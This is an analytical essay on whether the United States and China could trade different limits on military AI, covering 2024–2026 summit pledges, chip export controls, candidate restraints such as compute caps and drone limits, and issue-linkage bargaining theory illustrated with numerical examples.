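# Trading unlike limits on military AI between rival states

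## What an exchange of unlike restraints is, and what rivals have agreed so far

In an exchange of unlike restraints, each rival state accepts a different limit, one that the other side cares about. Rivals that limit their weapons usually accept the same rule instead, such as an equal cap on missiles or a ban on one type of missile. But the same rule can burden one state much more than the other, because they seldom have the same forces or fear the same things. Trading different limits is one way to avoid this. The United States and the Soviet Union tried such trades several times during the Cold War, with mixed results. The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have not tried one over military AI. So far they have made a handful of shared promises, mostly about keeping humans in charge.

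### From Lima to Shenzhen

The earliest of these promises dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quoted a White House statement that the two leaders saw a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary of the meeting made a similar point, according to a report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

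Neither country gave up much by promising to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that nobody had feared either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Beijing may have conceded something, though. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, 60 of the 100 countries present had adopted a non-binding pledge to the same effect, and GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* noted that China was not among them. It is unclear whether Beijing then changed its mind or simply preferred to deal with Washington alone.

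Official talks on AI safety between the United States and China stopped for two years (Thorbecke, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026). The halt ended in May 2026, when Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (CISS, Tsinghua University, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

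Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the fullest written record so far, and the two governments' versions nearly match. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists both commitments as the seventh of eight items. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese list still refers to AI.

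The channel's purpose remains vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to China's list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found the Chinese document light on details. The leaders' public statements also differed. On the day of their talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that its development should always stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

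The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two governments' accounts of the meeting differ. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It presents this as Xi's view rather than an agreement between the two men, and does not mention military decisions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

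The report of a military understanding comes from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC the day after the meeting that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". His remarks are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a less detailed source, reported agreement on guardrails without saying what they were. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent described the promise on television, but China left it out of its own account, so it is weak evidence of a commitment, though it does suggest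 that Beijing has no strong objection to the idea.

All of these are like-for-like pledges. Both sides promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear use, to attend the dialogue and to answer the phone. Neither made its promise in return for a different restriction on the other. Such pledges are a natural place for governments to start, since nobody has to work out what one limit is worth in terms of another. But so far they have ruled out only things that neither side seems to have been planning to do.

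### The chip rule

The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip exports on Monday 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, as Trump was setting off for Asia. The new rule closes a gap in the older controls, under which Chinese companies that could not buy the best American AI chips could still rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) confirms this restriction on remote access. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) adds that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for American licences to obtain advanced chips, and that the rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

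The rule may have been a bargaining move. Reuters noted that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. The same report also gives a domestic explanation, that the Commerce Department was under pressure for having let smuggled chips reach China. There is no sign that Washington offered to relax the rule in return for a Chinese limit on military AI. Xi would probably have been interested, since Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. But Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The two governments dealt with chips and military restraint separately rather than trading one for the other.

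### Four ways to obtain restraint

The standard definition of arms control is broad enough to cover everything above. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined it as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. The political scientists Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, complain that analysts often quote this definition but forget it when they look for models. The definition includes hotlines and promises that nobody has written into a treaty, and it doesn't require the two sides to give up the same thing or the same amount.

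A state that wants its rival to hold back can get there in four ways, which differ in what it gives in return.

- In a **like-for-like limit** both sides accept the same restriction on the same kind of system. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The same rule did not mean the same sacrifice, since the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles.
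- In an **unlike exchange** each side accepts a different restriction in return for the other's. The Cold War case that comes closest is the pair of SALT I agreements of 1972, which joined limits on missile defences to limits on offensive missiles.
- A **unilateral concession** is a restriction that a state accepts without making it depend on anything the rival does. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, before any treaty banned them.
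- In a **purchase of restraint** one side limits itself and the other pays, with money, trade or relief from sanctions. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was of this kind.

A purchase can be hard to distinguish from an exchange of unlike restraints. If the United States loosened its chip controls in return for a Chinese limit on some military use of AI, the deal would be a purchase, because China would be accepting a restraint and the United States would be giving market access. Yet the deal would also narrow the American lead in computing power, which has military value. The distinction still matters because a cheated buyer can stop providing what it promised, while a state that gave up a capability has to rebuild it.

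### The case against insisting on symmetry

Egel and Vaynman give the most direct defence of trading unlike limits, though they wrote about nuclear weapons and mainly about Russia. They criticise the American habits of treating some American systems as beyond negotiation and assuming that states must be at rough parity in a capability before they will want to limit it.

Egel and Vaynman argue against putting systems off limits in negotiations. They observe that American experts have long lists of what others should give up (Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, its new delivery systems, whatever China is building) but say much less about what the United States would offer in return. Their main example is missile defence. Since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, its negotiators have worked to avoid any limit on these systems, and in New START, the 2010 treaty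 on long-range nuclear forces, they accepted only a mention in the preamble. Egel and Vaynman think this is a poor use of a bargaining asset. Many studies have found that the defences do little against a nuclear attack, and many analysts think they push rivals to build more missiles. The sensible comparison is between what the defences are worth and what Washington could get by limiting them.

They argue that because Russia and the United States already disagree about which weapons make them safer, a deal that saves money and lowers risk for both may have to go beyond matching limits. They also argue that a state may want to limit a capability in which it leads, despite the common claim that it never will, because the agreement would freeze its lead. The weaker side may dislike the terms and still prefer them to what would happen without a deal.

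The logic of this last point is persuasive, but Egel and Vaynman's examples support it unevenly. New START let each side choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers under ceilings that were the same for both. The Treaty of Versailles disarmed Germany after a defeat. The Iran deal exchanged nuclear limits for sanctions relief. All three are asymmetric in some sense, but in none did two rivals of comparable strength each give up a different military capability. Egel and Vaynman show that states have accepted various kinds of unequal terms often enough that symmetry cannot be a precondition for arms control, but not that the particular trade at issue here is easy. They acknowledge that few specific deals would be viable, and that Washington might have to negotiate to discover which ones, since talks reveal what the other side really wants and where it is bluffing.

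They also argue that rivals should not wait for better relations before negotiating. States often negotiate without trusting each other to comply; each needs only to judge that the other sees some benefit in the deal. This matters for the United States and China, whose leaders can hold a friendly summit in the same week as a new round of export controls.

Thorbecke, a columnist on technology in Asia, takes nearly the opposite view for AI, arguing that talks on the gravest AI risks should stay apart from the rest of the economic contest and should not aim at a package deal. In Thorbecke's view, it would be enough for each side to see what the other fears and what it is doing about those fears. One reason is that Beijing is already suspicious. A social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological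 rise.

Both views may be right about different things. When both states fear the same accident, each already has reason to prevent it, and tying cooperation to tariffs or chips only adds ways for it to fail. But some restraints would require one side to give up a real advantage. A state will not accept those out of shared fear, so a rival that wants one will probably have to offer something in return.

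### What there is to limit

Four terms recur in discussions of what each state might limit. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that people use to train and run AI systems. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build, and the same model may be able to write business software and find weak points in an enemy's network. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. A *decision-support system* sorts intelligence and suggests targets or plans, but leaves the decision to a person.

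Bessent's formula covers only a corner of this. A rule that no major operation may begin without a human would forbid a machine from starting a war. It would not obviously affect a drone that picks its own targets after a commander has ordered the attack, or a decision-support system whose suggestions an officer approves in seconds, or the amount of compute that either military can use. A trade of unlike limits would have to reach into these areas, and it would raise problems that a shared promise mostly avoids:

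- What does each side have that the other wants limited, and would it part with it at any price?
- Can joining two limits produce a deal where separate talks on each would fail?
- How do negotiators decide that two different limits are worth the same, when they have no common unit to measure them in?
- Why would either side keep its word once breaking it becomes profitable?
- Can each side detect a violation early enough to do something about it?
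- Will governments and their publics accept a bargain as fair when their own loss is plain and the rival's is hard to see?

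## Which AI restraints each side could offer

States seldom give up weapons that work well. Lamberth and Scharre reviewed more than a century of attempts at arms control in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* and found that limits succeed most often on weapons that armed forces do not especially value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, which nearly every government condemns, but nuclear disarmament remains out of reach because no other weapon is as useful politically.

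An unlike exchange might avoid this problem, since a state may give up something useful in return for something it wants more. But both sides still need rules they can follow and check, and AI makes this difficult. Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI would fail because AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with no clear boundary. They think states could limit particular uses.

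Whether a state can trade a particular restraint depends on four properties:

- Can the rival see whether the giver is complying?
- Can the giver reverse the restraint quickly? If so, it risks less by offering it and can retaliate if the rival cheats. The receiver also gets less, because the restraint may disappear in a crisis.
- Can the giver grant it in parts? Two wary states can then trade a little at a time.
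- Does it cost the giver less than it is worth to the receiver? If neither side's restraint passes this test, a trade has nothing to offer.

### Training compute and model weights

The most far-reaching offer would be a cap on the computing power used to train a model. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), governments would have to prohibit training runs above a threshold, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory and restrict research that undermines the cap. Each state would also have to let its rivals verify these measures.

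The United States leads China by a wide margin in AI chips. According to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026), Huawei, China's main supplier, will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year. That amounts to less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. An equal cap would therefore bind American companies first, and a high one might bind only them. China would gain time to catch up, so Washington would want a large concession in return, not just a matching Chinese cap.

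Compliance with a cap on computing power is easier to see than compliance with most AI restraints, because chips are physical objects. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a cheat would need a great many of them, so a cap can still work despite some smuggling. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in relatively few large data centres. But Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no records and that states may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. A state can easily grant a cap in parts, since it is a number, and can withdraw it by starting a larger training run.

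A fixed cap on compute also weakens with time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs nine times the permitted compute today would fit under the cap in two years at the slow end of that range, and in about six months at the fast end. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

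China may have more to offer on model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of the leading open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi, and free models help them win users abroad. A promise to stop publishing weights, or to wait some months before each release, would lose them business. The United States would gain some assurance that terrorists and hostile states could not simply download a dangerous model.

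A public release is easy to see, but Barnett rates the release of catastrophically dangerous models as "almost impossible" to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. A government could also accidentally break a promise not to release a model. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model in 2023, but someone leaked it on the online forum 4chan.

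### Autonomous weapons

The Chinese military appears to want autonomous weapons in large numbers. Bresnick describes a study of thousands of its procurement documents, which include requests for drone swarms that coordinate their attacks and for large quantities of small, cheap drones. The United States has more experience of using AI in war. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the American campaigns against Venezuela and Iran and calls China's ambitions "clear but untested". China might therefore give up more under a limit on cheap drones, while the United States would probably give up more under a limit on AI targeting.

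Limits on military AI are hard to verify because outsiders cannot easily tell military software from civilian software, or which drones and satellites contain AI at all. Colin Kahl, a former American under-secretary of defence, calls this a "double-distinguishability problem" in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Inspections help only a little, because a state can update its software after the inspectors leave.

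Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting weapons features that a rival can observe. States worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles rather than only those with nuclear warheads. A state that offered this ban would give up more, since it would also lose drones steered by people, but it could not quickly undo the limit. States could instead regulate behaviour, for example how an uncrewed ship acts near other ships. They would give up less, but a software update could reverse the change at any time.

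Limits on drones are easy to divide by size, number or region, but past agreements give some reason to think that finely divided limits may not hold as well. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, have held better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as the old rules on bombing and submarine warfare. The American and Soviet nuclear treaties were complicated but still worked for long periods. They attribute this to the treaties needing agreement from only two parties and covering what each built in peacetime rather than how it fought. An exchange between Washington and Beijing could have both advantages.

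### Nuclear forces

Both governments have already promised human control of nuclear weapons, so neither can offer that promise as a new concession. Lamberth and Scharre also think that a rival could probably not see whether restrictions on AI in nuclear command were being followed.

A limit that covered more than the launch decision would be worth more. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) of Peking University argues that the problem extends beyond who controls that decision, because AI is present at many points in large systems of people and machines. It might sort warning data or suggest options without making the decision itself. Giving up those uses would be a real sacrifice, but they are just as hard to detect. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds that both countries show signs of putting more AI into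 nuclear-related systems even as they agree on human control, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

A promise not to use AI to hunt for the rival's nuclear forces would matter more than either. A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back after one, so some of its missiles or submarines have to survive. Qi warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy them. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons early or lose them. China probably has more to fear, because it has the smaller arsenal and Bresnick credits the United States with advantages under the sea and in space. But Chinese procurement documents show interest in underwater drones and sensor networks that could track American submarines.

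The United States could limit its use of AI to find China's land-based missiles, and China could limit its underwater sensors in return. This exchange looks promising, though neither Qi nor Bresnick proposes it. It would be hard to police because a rival might be able to count satellites or find sensors on the seabed, but could not see the software that searches their data. The American military would also be reluctant to give up systems that help it find conventional targets.

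### Cyber operations and shared testing

A state that limits AI-run cyberattacks gives up a way to blind or paralyse its opponent early in a war. The rival gains some confidence that a strange event in its networks is not the start of an attack. According to AsiaOne, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed in September 2026 that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare, and barring AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Kahl proposes that both sides promise not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command at all.

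It is hard to tell which country leads in cyber weapons, because such a weapon loses much of its value once the target knows about it. Compliance is also hard to verify. The victim may notice an attack without knowing whether a person ordered it or a program exceeded its instructions. Each country also has reasons to doubt the other's word. CNAS cites China's poor compliance with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accuses "a certain country" of attacking other nations' critical infrastructure.

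Accidents would make the promise even more fragile. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Germany and Britain at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. That restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in return. An AI program that accidentally entered the wrong network could undo the promise in a similar way.

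Promises to share information are the easiest to make in small steps. Kahl suggests that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI, though not the code, and notify each other of exercises with drone swarms. The United States would give up less, because it already publishes more of its rules, including a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. China is warier. In its white paper, it calls openness about intentions and policies the most useful kind of nuclear transparency and insists that each country should decide how much to reveal. If China took the same view of AI, it would need a good reason to share test results, because they could expose its weaknesses. If either side stopped sharing, the other would keep what it had already learned.

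### How the restraints compare

These ratings are rough, especially in the last column.

| Restraint | Who leads | Can the rival see compliance? | Quick to reverse? | Possible in parts? | Worth more than it costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | United States, by far | Mostly, except at military sites | Yes | Yes, by threshold | Doubtful for an American offer |
| No release of powerful model weights | China, in open models | Yes, but only after a release | Giver can release at once, but cannot undo it | Yes, by ability or delay | Possibly, for a Chinese offer |
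| Limits on armed drones | United States in experience | Yes for size and number, no for software | Slow for hardware, instant for software | Yes | Unclear |
| Human control of nuclear use | No clear leader | No | Yes | A little | Low cost and low value |
| No AI tracking of nuclear forces | Probably the United States | Sensors partly, software no | Software yes, sensors less so | Yes, by region or sensor | Possibly, on both sides |
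| Limits on AI cyberattacks | Unclear | Rarely | Yes | Yes, by target | Yes, if the rival believes it |
| Sharing of test methods | United States publishes more | Yes, though not whether it is complete | Future sharing only | Yes | Probably, for an American offer |

The restraints that sacrifice the least military capability are mostly the hardest to verify, so they are better suited to promises that both states make. A state would want stronger evidence of compliance before giving up a real capability in return for a rival's promise. Hardware provides that evidence, so states are more likely to trade limits on chips, drones and sensors, but these are also what militaries least want to lose.

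### Chips as payment

The United States could also offer to loosen its controls on chip exports, which would be a purchase of restraint rather than an exchange.

Chip access has some of the properties of a good concession, because China can tell at once whether it is getting the chips and Washington can adjust the amount. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule applies to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026).

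Rented computing is a safer concession for Washington to offer than chips because it is easier to reverse. Washington cannot take back a chip that has reached China, but it can order a data centre in Malaysia to stop renting to Chinese customers. Chinese companies clearly want rented computing, since Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on advanced American chips in other countries.

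*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay in the University of California San Diego publication China Focus, offers a test of whether chips give Washington leverage. It uses three conditions from William Norris, an expert on economic security at Texas A&M University, and concludes that the tariffs and export controls of the past decade met none of them.

Norris's condition of *asymmetry* requires the state applying pressure to need the trade less than its target does. China needs American chips, but the United States also needs trade with China. According to the essay, Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers earned more in China than at home, and China controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths. Events since then support this. Bresnick thinks that China's controls on rare earths scared the Trump administration into a softer technology policy.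 *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that after the November chip rule, Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for three other critical minerals but kept the option of retaliating.

*Inelasticity* means that the target cannot buy the same thing elsewhere. The essay's evidence is mostly about ordinary goods. Between 2017 and 2024 China's share of American imports fell by eight percentage points, while total imports kept rising as companies turned to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Advanced AI chips are harder to replace. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together hold 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Huawei's output is still tiny by American standards. So this condition probably holds for the best chips for now, though smuggling weakens it.

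The leverage that chip controls give Washington may not last long. Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that China's authorities do not want to rely on American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. Some evidence supports this. Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, but by June China had not approved imports, and Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, found in September that licensed chips were still not being shipped. Bresnick thinks that China wants both access to American chips and independence from them. This fits better with Xi's request for looser controls that same month, but it still implies that China will offer less in exchange for access as its own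 chips improve.

*Proportionality* requires a demand small enough for the target to accept. According to the essay, the controls effectively required China to accept American dominance indefinitely, which it would never do. In a trade, a state could ask for much less, such as a limit on underwater sensors or advance notice of drone exercises. Negotiators have more power to meet this condition than any other.

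Even a well-designed offer would have drawbacks for both governments. Bresnick notes that models from DeepSeek, which trains on American hardware, appear repeatedly in Chinese military procurement documents. Looser export controls would therefore help the military whose AI Washington was trying to limit. Beijing may also be reluctant to make concessions in return for lifting controls it regards as illegitimate. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes export controls as a tool for decoupling and describes access to peaceful technology as a legitimate right. Xiao (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that China sees the American controls as an attempt to contain it.

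### American and Chinese proposals

Most American proposals published in 2025 and 2026 are for talks or matched pledges. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommend an official dialogue on military AI, a leaders' summit and more meetings between experts. Stokes (2025), of CNAS, would extend the nuclear pledge to other nuclear powers and have officials work out how to implement and verify it. In May 2026, CNAS proposed expert-level talks on AI in nuclear operations and broader talks on conventional weapons. Kahl's list is the most concrete, but every item would bind both sides in the same way.

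CNAS also answers the objection that an agreement would bind the United States more than China. It replies that the United States already has a policy on military AI and can use talks to promote responsible behaviour without constraining its own capabilities. This may reassure American critics, but it also means the United States would be offering very little, so it could hardly expect China to accept a burdensome restraint in return.

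Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, come closer to proposing a real concession. They worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining an overwhelming lead in AI. To prevent this, they suggest that Washington show it would not use such a lead to threaten another country's survival. They argue that a lower risk of war would benefit the United States too, so this restraint would not be a gift to adversaries. But their proposal does not make American restraint conditional on Chinese restraint.

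Chinese scholars also mostly propose shared rules. Qi wants a channel for clarifying AI incidents and perhaps, later, limited sharing of testing practices. Sun Chenghao, who takes part in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, suggests advance notice of deployments and a set of military uses off limits to everyone, which he calls "red lines". Xiao uses "red lines" to mean areas too sensitive for cooperation, and would start with safety principles and other less sensitive matters. An exchange of real capabilities would have to cover the areas Xiao wants to leave alone.

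China's white paper is the fullest official statement. In it the government calls for human control of weapons, promises not to join an AI arms race and asks for a framework under the United Nations. It also makes several one-sided demands, urging an unnamed "certain country" to stop developing global missile defences and placing missiles near its rivals. In the passages on military AI, the government does not name any Chinese system it would limit in return.

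Neither these proposals nor the arrangements that the two governments made in September 2026 exchange unlike restraints. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two. Qi doubts that either side will make the first concession on military AI. Even if both were willing to trade, someone would need the authority to negotiate. China has placed AI under its Foreign Ministry's arms control department. AsiaOne notes that in Washington responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, while the Commerce Department controls the chips.

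## How linking two issues can create a bargain

No government is known to have offered one AI restraint in return for a different one, so the case for such a trade rests mainly on the theory of *issue linkage*. Linking issues means settling them together, so that agreement on one depends on agreement on the others.

### Two limits that fail alone

The economists Tollison and Willett (1979) argued in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that linking issues can benefit both sides, for the same reason that ordinary trade does. Two governments may fail to agree on one issue because nearly all the benefit would go to one of them. If an agreement on a second issue would mostly benefit the other, settling both together can leave each government better off. The economists noted that most of the well-known linkage proposals of their day looked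 more like attempts by a country that was strong on one issue to win concessions on others.

The winner could instead compensate the loser with money, but governments seldom pay each other for concessions, and rivals are even less willing to. Linkage can get round this obstacle, according to Tollison and Willett, whose view Vaaßen summarises in a student paper. It requires what McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls "offsetting distributional patterns", which arise when states care most about different issues. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024), a study of bargaining in crises, notes that even enemies can sometimes link issues to reach an agreement that both sides prefer to conflict, when no such agreement exists on a single issue.

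In an invented example, State A is good at using AI to track mobile missiles, and State B has large swarms of autonomous drones. With a limit on A's tracking, A would lose 4 points and B would gain 7, because B's missiles would be safer. With a limit on B's swarms, B would lose 3 and A would gain 6. B has little ability to track A's missiles, so with a limit on B's tracking, B would lose only 1 and A would gain only 1.

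| Agreement | Result for A | Result for B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A limits tracking | −4 | +7 | A refuses |
| Only B limits swarms | +6 | −3 | B refuses |
| A limits tracking, B limits swarms | +2 | +4 | Both accept |
| Both limit tracking | −3 | +6 | A refuses |

The like-for-like limit on tracking fails because A would give up a real advantage and get almost nothing back. A like-for-like limit on swarms could fail for the opposite reason. If A has so few drones that it would lose only 1 from its own limit and B would gain only 1 from it, then A would have a net gain of 5 and B a net loss of 2. If the two governments linked the tracking and swarm limits, A would gain 2 and B would gain 4, as in the unlike exchange. The treaty would look symmetrical, although each state would make its main sacrifice on a different weapon.

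Each state compares only its own gains and losses. A gains 6 and loses 4, and B gains 7 and loses 3. Neither has to know whether A's 6 is larger than B's 7, though in practice negotiators will argue about whether the two limits are equal.

The Carnegie Endowment (2020), a Washington think tank, proposed a bargain of this kind. The United States would work with China on missile defence, for example by studying how to build interceptors with less effect on China's nuclear forces. In return, China would consider saying more about the size of its arsenal and its plans for it. China has long relied on secrecy to protect a small arsenal, so openness used to be risky. According to the proposal, that risk has fallen because China's missiles are now more varied and mobile, and their survival depends less on hiding their number. A trade that was impossible ten years ago may become possible simply because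 one side's concession has become less risky.

### How an extra issue can spoil a deal

The results in the table are relative to the *no-agreement outcome*, which is what each state expects if the talks fail. The set of deals that both states prefer to that outcome is the *zone of possible agreement*. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines how this zone changes when negotiators add or remove issues. In the example, talks about A's tracking alone have no zone, and adding B's swarms creates one. Adding another issue can enlarge it. If advance notice of military exercises had a drawback of 1 and a benefit of 2 for each state, including it would raise each state's gain by 1.

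Sebenius found that adding an issue can also shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement. Suppose A also asks B to stop publishing the weights of its AI models. If this would reduce B's gain by 3 and increase A's by 1, A's gain would rise from 2 to 3 while B's would fall from 4 to 1. Both would still benefit from the deal, but their combined gain would be smaller and B would be close to rejecting it. If the extra demand would reduce B's gain by 5, B would lose 1 overall and reject the whole package, including the trade it had been ready to accept.

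Removing an issue can therefore help as much as adding one. This is why Thorbecke's advice to keep talks on the most serious AI risks separate from economic competition makes sense.

Sebenius also describes additions that benefit only the stronger side, which is the leverage Tollison and Willett had in mind. If B could credibly threaten A with a harm worth 5, A would accept the limit on its tracking and get nothing in return, since losing 4 is better than losing 5. The threat would work by making A's no-agreement outcome worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a fictional example. An American company builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if American development continues. Washington accepts monitoring that falls mostly on itself and perhaps gives China older models or a share of the economic benefits.

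An offer may be hard to tell from a threat. If Washington tightened its chip controls and then offered to relax them in return for a Chinese limit on drones, American officials might call this a trade, but Beijing would probably conclude that Washington was demanding a concession for restoring access it had just taken away.

Packages are also harder to negotiate than single issues. Sebenius warns of unexpected connections between issues, the effort the talks require and how much information negotiators need. According to Vaaßen, Tollison and Willett thought linkage would become burdensome when many parties took part or each party represented many interests. An exchange between Washington and Beijing would have only two parties, but each contains armed services, ministries and companies that want different things.

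The table treats each state as a single person who adds up gains and losses. In a real government, the officers who would lose the tracking system may get no benefit from facing fewer drones, and they may be influential enough to block the deal. Linkage can sometimes help overcome such domestic resistance. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American farm-trade talks with Japan and the European Union and argued that linkage did this by raising the stakes for other groups.

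Lee (2026), in *Electoral logics of trade coalitions*, is more cautious. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed after the Clinton administration added side agreements on labour and the environment, but major unions and environmental groups still opposed it. Lee finds that whether such additions win votes depends on legislators' electoral incentives, and suggests that rising polarisation may make them less useful. A broad package on military AI could give the US Congress more reasons both to support it and to object.

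### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

In the example, B gains twice as much as A. A may refuse the deal because of this gap alone if it regards B as its main military rival, even though the deal would leave A better off than no deal. According to the *relative-gains objection*, states care about how much they gain compared with their rivals, because a rival that gains more may become dangerous.

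To include the objection in the arithmetic, suppose each state subtracts *k* times the other's gain from its own. The exchange is then worth 2 − 4*k* to A, so A refuses once *k* exceeds one half. It is worth 4 − 2*k* to B, which stays positive until *k* reaches 2. The state with the smaller gain therefore blocks the deal.

Negotiators can respond by changing the terms. If B accepted a stricter limit on its swarms that reduced its own gain by 1 and raised A's by 1, both states would gain 3. A would then refuse only if *k* exceeded 1. In general, when both states use the same *k*, neither will accept a gain smaller than *k* times the other's. If *k* is 0.8 and one state gains 3, the other's gain has to be between 2.4 and 3.75. This makes the negotiation much harder, both because the range is narrow and because each state now has to estimate what the deal is worth to its rival, which it could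 ignore in the simple version.

When *k* reaches 1 for both states, the contest is *zero-sum*, meaning that each state counts any gain to the other as an equal loss to itself. A limit then hurts the state that accepts it exactly as much as it helps the other. If A loses 4 from its own limit and B gains 4, while B loses 3 from its own limit and A gains 3, the exchange leaves A worse off by 1 and B better off by 1. Different numbers could favor A or leave both states where they started, but they could never make both better off. Adding more issues would not help, because the gains and losses on each would also sum to zero.

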